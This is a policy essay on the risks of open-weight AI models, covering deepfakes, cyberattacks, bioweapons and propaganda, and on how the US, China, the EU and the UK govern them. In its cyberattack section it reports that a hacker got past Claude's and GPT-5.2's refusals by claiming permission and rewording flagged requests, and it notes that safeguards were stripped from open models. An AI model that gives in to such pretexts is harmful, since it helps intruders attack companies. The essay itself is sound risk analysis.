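Marginal risk can mislead when many developers each use it to judge their own model. Suppose criminals break into 40 companies a month without any open model and 60 with at least one (these numbers are invented). Two developers then release equally good open models. Withdrawing either model would change nothing, because criminals would use the other, so each appears to add no risk even though together they add 20 break-ins a month.

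The shifting baseline in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss is a related problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk can compound from one release to the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the last a "slippery slope".

A developer can control only what its own release adds, so withholding a model usually protects few people if its capabilities are already free to download. However, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as bad health advice, tend to increase with the number of users. A model no more capable than its rivals can therefore still add harm by reaching new people.

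But a government also needs to know how much harm all open models have done together, which requires comparing the present with a world without them. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this because the analyst can choose any baseline, including a hypothetical one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say whether they are comparing a model with the technology that existed before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Reporting both would be better, since the older baseline shows the total increase in risk and the newer one shows what a particular decision would change.

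### Sexual images made without consent

People faked sexual images with Photoshop long before modern AI, but it took time and skill. By 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women, Kapoor and colleagues report. Most early AI tools gave unconvincing results or were hard to use.

Two image generators released in 2022 allow a rough comparison between closed and open models. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 through a service it controlled. OpenAI had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, and it blocked explicit requests and suspended suspicious users. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on poorly filtered images from the web. The model came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded it could easily switch the filter off.

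Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers got some explicit pictures past its safeguards. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion, however, became effective tools for making such images. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, let users teach a model what someone looked like from three to five photographs, so a few pictures from social media were enough to target a classmate or colleague.

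The two models also differed in their training data, so openness does not explain the whole contrast. An open model trained on well-filtered images would probably have done less harm. But users needed the weights to switch off Stable Diffusion's filter, retrain the model on explicit pictures and pass on the result. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined models shared on Civitai and Hugging Face for generating images of identifiable people. The models' descriptions suggest that many are meant for sexual content, which both sites' terms forbid.

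Reports of harm have risen sharply, but the counts do not separate open models from closed ones. The American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These cover abuse images and other kinds of exploitation, such as guides to grooming children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, found 13 realistic AI videos of abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The 26,362% rise it announced is so large because the 2024 count was so low.

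Kamachee and colleagues also tried to find out which open video models people use for explicit material. Alibaba's Wan models accounted for 94% of the explicit videos they counted on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos, so Wan was the most popular model there for both kinds. The difference was larger on Reddit, where Wan had 40% of the search results in three forums for explicit content and 16% in three ordinary ones. The researchers compared open models only with each other, and they assumed that explicit content in general is a good guide to content made without consent.

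Closed models can also do serious harm. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's Grok got it to undress people in photographs posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI could restrict the feature once the public objected, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's laptops.

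Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models added considerable risk here and that good defences would be hard to find. Many image models run on an ordinary phone, so removing them all is hopeless. Websites can still take down the images and refuse to host models built to make them. Open models did add harm in this case, though nobody knows how many of the images people would have made with other tools.

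### Cyberattacks

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes. The researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

That judgement now looks out of date. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the stages of a break-in. People built these frameworks to test their own or their clients' security. Artex, the one attracting most attention, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission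 in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network.

The NCSC blames the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without permission, for example by using stolen accounts. So attackers have been using closed models too, and Martin doesn't say how much each kind was used. Some of the frameworks, such as PentAGI, are open source, so their openness may have contributed as much as that of any model weights.

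The agency also said that the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. But attackers could now work faster, search more thoroughly and pay less. This still counts as added harm if it leads to more successful break-ins.

A case from earlier in the year shows how much an attacker can do with closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files. He gave the models vague instructions and told them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and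 each time he reworded the request and continued.

Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same on his own machine with Qwen 3.6, an open model. An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, gives this some support. According to Uren, the evaluators found it competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. But the hacker used closed models, so a lack of open ones would not have stopped him.

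Counting attacks that involve open models therefore overstates the harm those models have added. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers used open models in 70 successful break-ins, and that 45 of these would have happened anyway through resold access to closed models or older tools. Open models would then have added 25. Nobody has good figures for how many such break-ins there have been or how many would have happened anyway.

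Public records have the opposite bias, because most detailed accounts of AI misuse come from companies that monitor their own closed models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored, so Anthropic's records probably understate their activity.

Open models have probably added to the harm from cyberattacks. They are cheap, and nobody can close the account of an attacker who runs one privately. Without them, attackers would face higher prices and occasional bans, which would probably reduce the number of attacks. But open models, resellers and attack software all improved or spread at about the same time, so the rise since September does not show how much each contributed.

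### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology comes from tests and trials because there is no known attack to study. Much of it concerns closed models, but it is still relevant to open ones, which usually reach a similar general ability within months.

Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, in which people with a language model and internet access did not do significantly better than people with internet access alone. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Models have since become much more capable. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested models on practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

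A high score on such a test does not mean that a model can turn a beginner into a capable virologist. The research group Active Site tested this in mid-2025 with a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

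A simple calculation helps explain how a model can answer questions very well and still add little. If a project has five stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%.

| Effect of the model | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| No help | 3% |
| Makes one stage, such as planning, certain to succeed | 6% |
| Raises every stage from 50% to 60% | 8% |
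| Raises every stage from 50% to 90% | 59% |

Perfect advice on one stage only doubles a small chance of success. But the gains from help at every stage multiply, so a model that becomes good at guiding practical work could increase the danger quickly. The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Open models have since reached similar general ability, but without lasting safeguards.

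The added harm from open models is therefore unknown for biological weapons, and it could be close to zero. But a successful attack could kill a very large number of people, so even a small increase in its probability would matter, and a trial with 153 participants could not detect an increase that small.

### Armies and propagandists

States depend less on published weights than criminals do. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and analysing military intelligence. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta dismissed that version of Llama as outdated.

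The researchers' paper is not evidence that soldiers used the tool. China also has better models of its own now. Reuters later reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. The Chinese army could presumably have got DeepSeek's help even if the company had kept its weights private. Openness probably matters more to a hostile government with no strong AI developers, but there is little public evidence about such cases.

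Military use is also not harmful in itself, and people will judge it by which country's army is involved. Within days of the ChatBIT report, Meta said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

Propaganda offers a better comparison, because one Russian-linked operation has used both closed and open models. The security company Recorded Future found in 2024 that CopyCop, a network of fake news websites, was using OpenAI's technology to rewrite articles. By 2025 it had switched to versions of Llama 3 that it ran itself, with the safeguards removed. A separate study by Morgan Wack and colleagues found that a website linked to the same operator published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted an OpenAI model in 2023. Readers found the articles about as persuasive as before.

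So the operation got the main benefit, cheap articles in large quantities, from a closed model. Open weights then protected it from losing its account. That helped the propagandists, but its effect on the public is unknown. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. But outside experiments, people have to come across an article before it can persuade them, and many fake news sites have few readers.

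### What defenders gain

Open models also help prevent attacks. A power company may be unwilling to send the code of its control systems to an outside service, but it can run an open model on a machine with no internet connection. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists such private use among the benefits of open models. It also argues that if American officials restricted foreign models, they would learn less about them while everyone else went on using them. Independent testing is much easier when evaluators can run a model without the developer's permission.

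The lower cost of open models helps organisations that could not afford to check all their software with a frontier model. Uren reports that security researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models, even though closed ones are more capable. Nobody seems to have counted the attacks this work has prevented, so nobody can subtract them from the attacks that open models have made easier.

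The Initiative, which exists to promote openness, also says that research it cited found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This claim is stronger and harder to accept. An open model's safeguards are so easy to remove that the claim can be true, at most, of the misuse researchers have observed.

Access to the same model does not help attackers and defenders equally, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a company has 20 systems connected to the internet, each with an independent 5% chance of having a weakness that would let an attacker in. The chance that at least one system has such a weakness is about 64%.

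| Situation | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| A person has time to check three systems | 14% |
| An AI agent checks all 20 | 64% |
| An AI agent checks all 20 after the company has fixed half the weaknesses | 40% |
| An AI agent checks all 20 after the company has fixed 85% of the weaknesses | 14% |

Easy, thorough searching for weaknesses raises the risk more than fourfold in this example, and the company has to fix most of its weaknesses to bring the risk back to its original level. The company can use the same model to find them, but someone still has to repair them.

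Defenders can examine their own code and records, which an outsider usually can't see, and current attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. According to Martin, the NCSC's David Chismon still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's server, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its own agent shuts down the wrong one.

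These remarks are about AI in general, since open models alone would shift the balance between attackers and defenders in the same direction as closed models alone. Openness mainly removes the option of letting trusted defenders use a capability before attackers can.

### Can the public repair a model as it repairs software?

Supporters of open models often argue that public inspection makes them safer, as it does with open-source software. Inspection works well for software because someone who finds a faulty line of code can propose a correction, the maintainers publish it, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). At that point, experts had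 not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

Public code also helps attackers. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the NCSC expects people to use frontier AI extensively to look for flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. The public benefits only if developers fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.

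Weights are much harder to repair. An outsider may discover that a model writes insecure code, but there is no faulty line to correct among billions of numbers. Usually somebody has to train the model further, which costs money and can change its behaviour in other ways. A company that fine-tuned the old version then has to fine-tune the new one. Firms that build on an open model inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and may never install the fix.

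People install security updates to protect themselves, and a bank would want a corrected model for the same reason if the old one leaked customers' data. But refusals mostly protect other people from the user, so a criminal has no reason to install a version that refuses more often.

The comparison with software therefore works fairly well for faults that hurt the person running the model, but poorly for deliberate misuse. Outside testing is valuable in both cases because it can warn buyers away from a bad model and help developers improve the next one, but it can't make the copies criminals already have any safer.

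## What have governments done about open models?

The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all promote open models, and none has imposed a general ban on them. The EU has binding rules that favour open-source developers within limits. China makes companies register some releases and has drafted wider export controls. American policy consists mostly of plans, threats and voluntary agreements. The United Kingdom tests models but cannot stop anyone from publishing one.

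Headlines often treat a leak or a draft as if it were a law, so the table keeps them apart.

| | In force | Plan, draft or voluntary | Only reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export rules that leave published weights alone | 2025 plan to encourage open models; September 2026 accord with AI companies | Pressure on businesses to avoid Chinese models; a safety review that leaves out American open models |
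| China | Duty to register some technology exports, since 16 October 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies, with automatic licences for open releases | Talks in July about stopping foreign downloads; DeepSeek's registration |
| European Union | AI Act, with a partial exemption for open-source models | Support for open source in public purchasing | |
| United Kingdom | No general law on AI models | Government testing; a fund for open-source developers; a proposed international compact | |

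### American plans and threats

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, had studied the question at President Biden's request and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government gather evidence, decide in advance which signs of danger would call for action, and keep the option of restricting later models.

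Biden's officials followed this advice in January 2025, when they wrote the first American export controls on model weights. Their rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted all published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since foreigners could already get that capability for free. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

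President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed federal agencies to encourage open models, in the hope that American ones would become the standard for business and research abroad. It let each developer decide whether to publish its models. It also proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and called for the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. The plan is not a law, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

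Four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that officials were again considering how to limit the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the report. Officials had already considered several measures:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could warn businesses about Chinese models.
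- An executive order could make American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chain security against open Chinese models.

These ideas stalled because other officials worried about the effect on innovation. Several of those officials have since left. By July the administration reportedly preferred to discourage Chinese models through government purchasing, threats of blacklisting and public warnings. One source called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

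The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a company, so putting a laboratory on it may not stop Americans from using its open models. Someone who downloads a model from a public website sends the developer nothing. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans have gone on using its GLM models. According to the ChinaTechNews.com summary, a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology unless the government granted a licence, but that seems wrong, or at least too simple. A listing would still worry corporate lawyers, which may be enough for officials who want businesses to look elsewhere.

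The liability order could have had more effect. A hosting company that earns a few cents per million tokens could hardly afford to be liable for a bank's losses from a hidden backdoor, so it would probably stop offering Chinese models even without a government ban.

The clearest precedent for restricting open models is in government purchasing. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Such rules cover only public employees, but companies that sell to the government may adopt them too.

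The White House adviser David Sacks responded on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The industry's letter and Dario Amodei's statement, both opposing a ban, followed within about a week. In late November Chinese models still handled more than half the traffic on OpenRouter, an American service, so any pressure from officials had not driven them out.

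The administration seems to be gentler with American open models. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that these models are exempt from new guidelines for reviewing the safety of frontier models. The review is supposed to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish its framework.

If the report is right, the government reviews closed models but exempts open ones, which their developers cannot correct after release. The exemption may do little harm while American open models lag behind the most advanced models. But while the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption would end if one caught up. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examines open models from China, but it usually has to wait until they are released.

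The White House also has a broader accord with AI companies, dated 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, are among the six. Safety teams and audits may influence what a company releases, but they do not forbid any release.

### What Beijing means by controllability

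On 17 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also asked for "security and controllability" and ended by urging better safeguards against losing control of AI. Some observers concluded from the speech that China had committed itself to open weights, but the phrase about open source dates from a Chinese plan of 2017, before large language models existed.

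Chinese officials could stop companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that the officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The benefits of open releases include influence abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services and pressure on expensive American rivals. Open releases also suit start-ups that have too few chips to serve every user themselves.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for Beijing to crack down on open models than their potential use by dissidents, which is the reason many people expect. Webster doubts the dissident explanation because running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience online has to pass several identity checks.

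The Chinese government was already discussing controls. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) described reported meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The ideas ranged from simple licences for weaker models to close monitoring of stronger ones. The ministry also asked companies whether they could stop foreign users from downloading weights, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West’s access* (2026).

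The measures China proposed on 16 October were much milder than that. Its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue that governs technology exports. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. They can export any other technology without a licence, but must register the contracts.

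A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, according to the translation in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026):

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten best models on leading public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second test. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, would not, but it could still have been restricted under the third if it had ranked high enough when Z.ai released it. The third test will keep up with progress better than the other two, but a developer cannot be sure in advance where its model will rank.

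The draft would also restrict exports based on training data. Companies could not export models trained on "core data", China's legal term for the information most important to national security and the economy. They would need a licence to export a model of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

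### When a Chinese model counts as an export

China's commerce ministry treats something as an export if it moves restricted technology out of China. Using a model on a server in Shanghai to answer a Brazilian customer's questions is not an export, but installing the model on the customer's own server is. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's answers for several cases.

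| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes it as open source | Can get an automatic licence |
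| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry expects automatic licences to let companies export practically as soon as they apply.

A company would have to wait for approval to give its model to one foreign bank, but it could publish the same model to the whole world almost at once. The bank could then install it without a licence, because the technology would be public. A developer in a hurry would therefore have a reason to publish, which most export controls do not encourage.

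Automatic licences would still be useful to the government, because officials would hear about each major release and have an established procedure to tighten if a model alarmed them. Webster points out that officials could already stop a release, which suggests that the draft would change the procedure more than the government's power.

Openness might not help a developer whose model falls into the prohibited category. The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate or alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro can already break into simulated company networks. It is unclear whether officials would treat a general model with such skills as prohibited, restricted or neither. The classification matters because a company cannot get any kind of licence for a prohibited technology.

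The draft also covers agents. Token Runner gives the thresholds as breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools. In January 2026, nine months before the draft appeared, Moonshot advertised that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 agents, so an ordinary commercial product had already passed the 60-agent threshold. At this pace, the ministry may often have to remove technologies from the catalogue, as it has promised to do once they are no longer advanced, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

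*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, gives the official case for the controls. It quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who argues that other major economies also control technology exports and that China needs to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best work. The ministry puts more emphasis on the danger that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

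China and the United States have taken nearly opposite approaches to AI exports. The June order against Anthropic treated access to a closed model as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a novel step. China's draft restricts transfers of the model itself but not access to it. Each approach suits the country's industry in a way, because the strongest American models are available only as services, while Chinese models are often available as files. But China's approach would be much less disruptive for foreign customers, who could keep using a service without proving their nationality.

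### Registration has already begun

One part of the Chinese policy did not wait for the final catalogue. Since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports they had started but not finished. In Announcement No. 48, the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), applies this duty when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
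- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns such technology.

The ministry can add other cases by issuing a notice. Companies have to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. These requirements suit a contract between two firms better than a public download, which has no single recipient and no price.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". This wording makes registration sound more like a permit than it is. Token Runner stresses that registration is not a licence, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that the companies' models were on sale abroad long before then.

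The evidence of registration is stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered several models for open release and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Some of those models had not yet been released, so a company can register a model before releasing it. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the source for its registration remains the CCTV-linked account.

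The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the registration duty remains in force until a revised catalogue takes effect. The duty has not stopped large releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the proposed size limit, in November, when the duty was already in force.

### Where Europe's exemption for open source ends

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on open models among the four. It has two exemptions, one for AI systems and one for the general-purpose models inside them.

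The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they fall into a category that it regulates for everyone. These categories include prohibited uses, such as social scoring, and high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots and deepfake tools also have to meet transparency rules. A company that turns an open model into software for ranking applicants is therefore not exempt, even though the model was free.

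The second exemption is for developers of general-purpose models, such as GLM or Llama. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Open-source developers are exempt from this, and those outside the EU don't need to appoint a European representative. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. That last duty affects most open-weight developers, because they tend to keep their data secret.

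To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and license the model so that people can use, change and share it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence therefore fails, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does too. The MIT licence that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2 passes.

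The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely because a model is highly capable. The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by this estimate took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens but used only 37 billion weights for each token, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3 still did better than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison. The Commission can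 still designate a model below the threshold, such as V3, because of its abilities or its number of users.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, 3% would be about $6 billion. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

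These duties do not fit open models perfectly. The developer of an open model cannot report incidents it never hears about because they happen on private computers. Protecting weights against theft matters before release but makes little sense once the weights are public.

The EU has also promised to promote open source. *Mozilla President* (Surman, 2026) lists support for start-ups and for open alternatives at every level of AI, and new purchasing guidelines that would favour open source. Surman is an interested party because Mozilla invests in open AI, but the commitments fit Europe's worries after the June shutdown.

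### Testing and diplomacy in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, which needs companies' agreement to test closed models before release. Anyone can test a model once its weights are published, which makes the institute's work easier, but by then a bad result can only serve as a warning.

The government has proposed banning one narrow class of models. A bill introduced in February 2025 would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The ban would apply to the file itself, including private copies, and is easier to justify than a wider ban because such a tool has no legitimate use.

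Surman reports that Britain has also announced an Open Source Builder's Fund and wants to become the "home of global open source AI talent".

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. His office said the country would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

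The proposal is too general to show how it would treat open models. Independent checks of these models would be easy to arrange, at least after release. Human oversight would be harder to guarantee, because people running private copies would decide how much to keep.

### Why governments want both

These policies look less contradictory when we consider which models each government has in mind. The US government wants the world to build on American open models and worries about American companies building on Chinese ones. The Chinese government is happy for foreigners to use Qwen or DeepSeek, but doesn't want them to get models trained on its most sensitive data. European governments mostly use models made by others, so they want open models as a fallback, and they want rules that protect their citizens whoever the developer is.

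Governments also disagree internally, so a policy that seems inconsistent may be a compromise between departments. In Washington, officials concerned with innovation blocked the early proposals against Chinese models, but they lost influence when some of them left. FDD describes a similar conflict in Beijing between spreading Chinese models as widely as possible and guarding against their growing ability to attack computers.

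The benefits of open models also come sooner than the dangers. Soon after a release, a government gets cheaper software, goodwill from start-ups and influence abroad. The danger depends on what later models can do, which officials cannot yet measure. This tempts governments to promote existing models and prepare controls for future ones. The NTIA recommended roughly this approach in 2024, and China's automatic licences would work in a similar way.

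But if a government waits until a release convinces it to restrict open models, it cannot undo that release. It would help to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction. Of the four governments, the EU has come closest to doing this in law, but its threshold is based on the number of training operations, which is a poor measure of what a model can do. China's draft adds a test of ability, but the test depends on whether a model ranks in the top ten. A model could therefore reach a dangerous level of ability without meeting the test if ten more capable models already existed.

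The US and Chinese governments share some worries. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If an open model caused a serious incident in both countries, officials could use this channel to contact each other.

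## Could a government stop open models from spreading?

A government can usually stop a company on its own territory from publishing a model. It cannot recall a model that is already public, though it can make it harder to find and more expensive to run. How far it can limit a model's spread depends largely on where in the model's production and distribution it can still intervene.

### One order against one model

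Suppose an American company has trained a powerful model and plans to publish the weights. Government testers find that it can break into well-defended networks, and the president orders everyone to stop making, distributing and using it. Assume for now that the law allows such an order.

Training is the easiest activity to detect. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft rules, would occupy 30,000 chips for over three months if each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Few companies have that many chips, and cloud providers know who rents them. But this model is already finished, so officials could only prevent a successor. Controlling chips would not stop people from altering it either, because fine-tuning with a millionth of the operations would take one eight-chip server about nine hours. Tighter limits on chip sales would slow some rival developers, but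 also universities and companies with no interest in the model.

A government's best chance to stop a model from spreading is to order the developer not to release the weights while they are still private. Only a few machines hold the file at that point, and the company's executives have reason to obey because they could go to prison if they don't. Hospitals and start-ups would lose a model they could have run themselves, although the company may still be able to sell it as a closed service. The company would also have to guard the file from thieves, since a single leak would defeat the order.

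If a government's order arrives a day after a model is published, the developer can only stop distributing copies. A broadly worded order might also stop it from publishing corrections, which would leave lawful users with known faults. Officials may have little time to act before publication. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model. Only the Chinese government could have ordered the company to stop.

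Hugging Face is an American company and would probably remove the file within hours. Alibaba runs a similar site in China, ModelScope, and would have no reason to obey. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take down plans for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The weights of a large model take up far more space, which would deter some people from copying them.

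The sites would also have to decide what to do about modified versions. Developers have built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. If the order covered modified versions, a site would have to find them all and delete a lot of harmless work. If the order didn't cover them, someone could change a few weights and upload the model again.

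Once a model is public, a government has the most influence over it through cloud providers, because few people own machines that can run a large model. Some providers offer the model themselves and charge by the token, so they know what they are running and can withdraw it. Others only rent out machines, and the customer chooses what to install. To enforce a government order against the model, they would have to inspect customers' files, so a hospital that rents machines to keep its records private would lose some of that privacy. Stout thinks the firms that provide access to models are often the best placed to deal with misuse. That seems right for providers that offer the model themselves, but less so for those that only rent out machines.

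Companies with their own copies would mostly obey a ban, since an auditor or a former employee could expose them. They would also bear much of the burden. According to the industry's July letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), customers do not want to lose the knowledge they have built up. A bank that had fine-tuned the banned model would have to start again with another.

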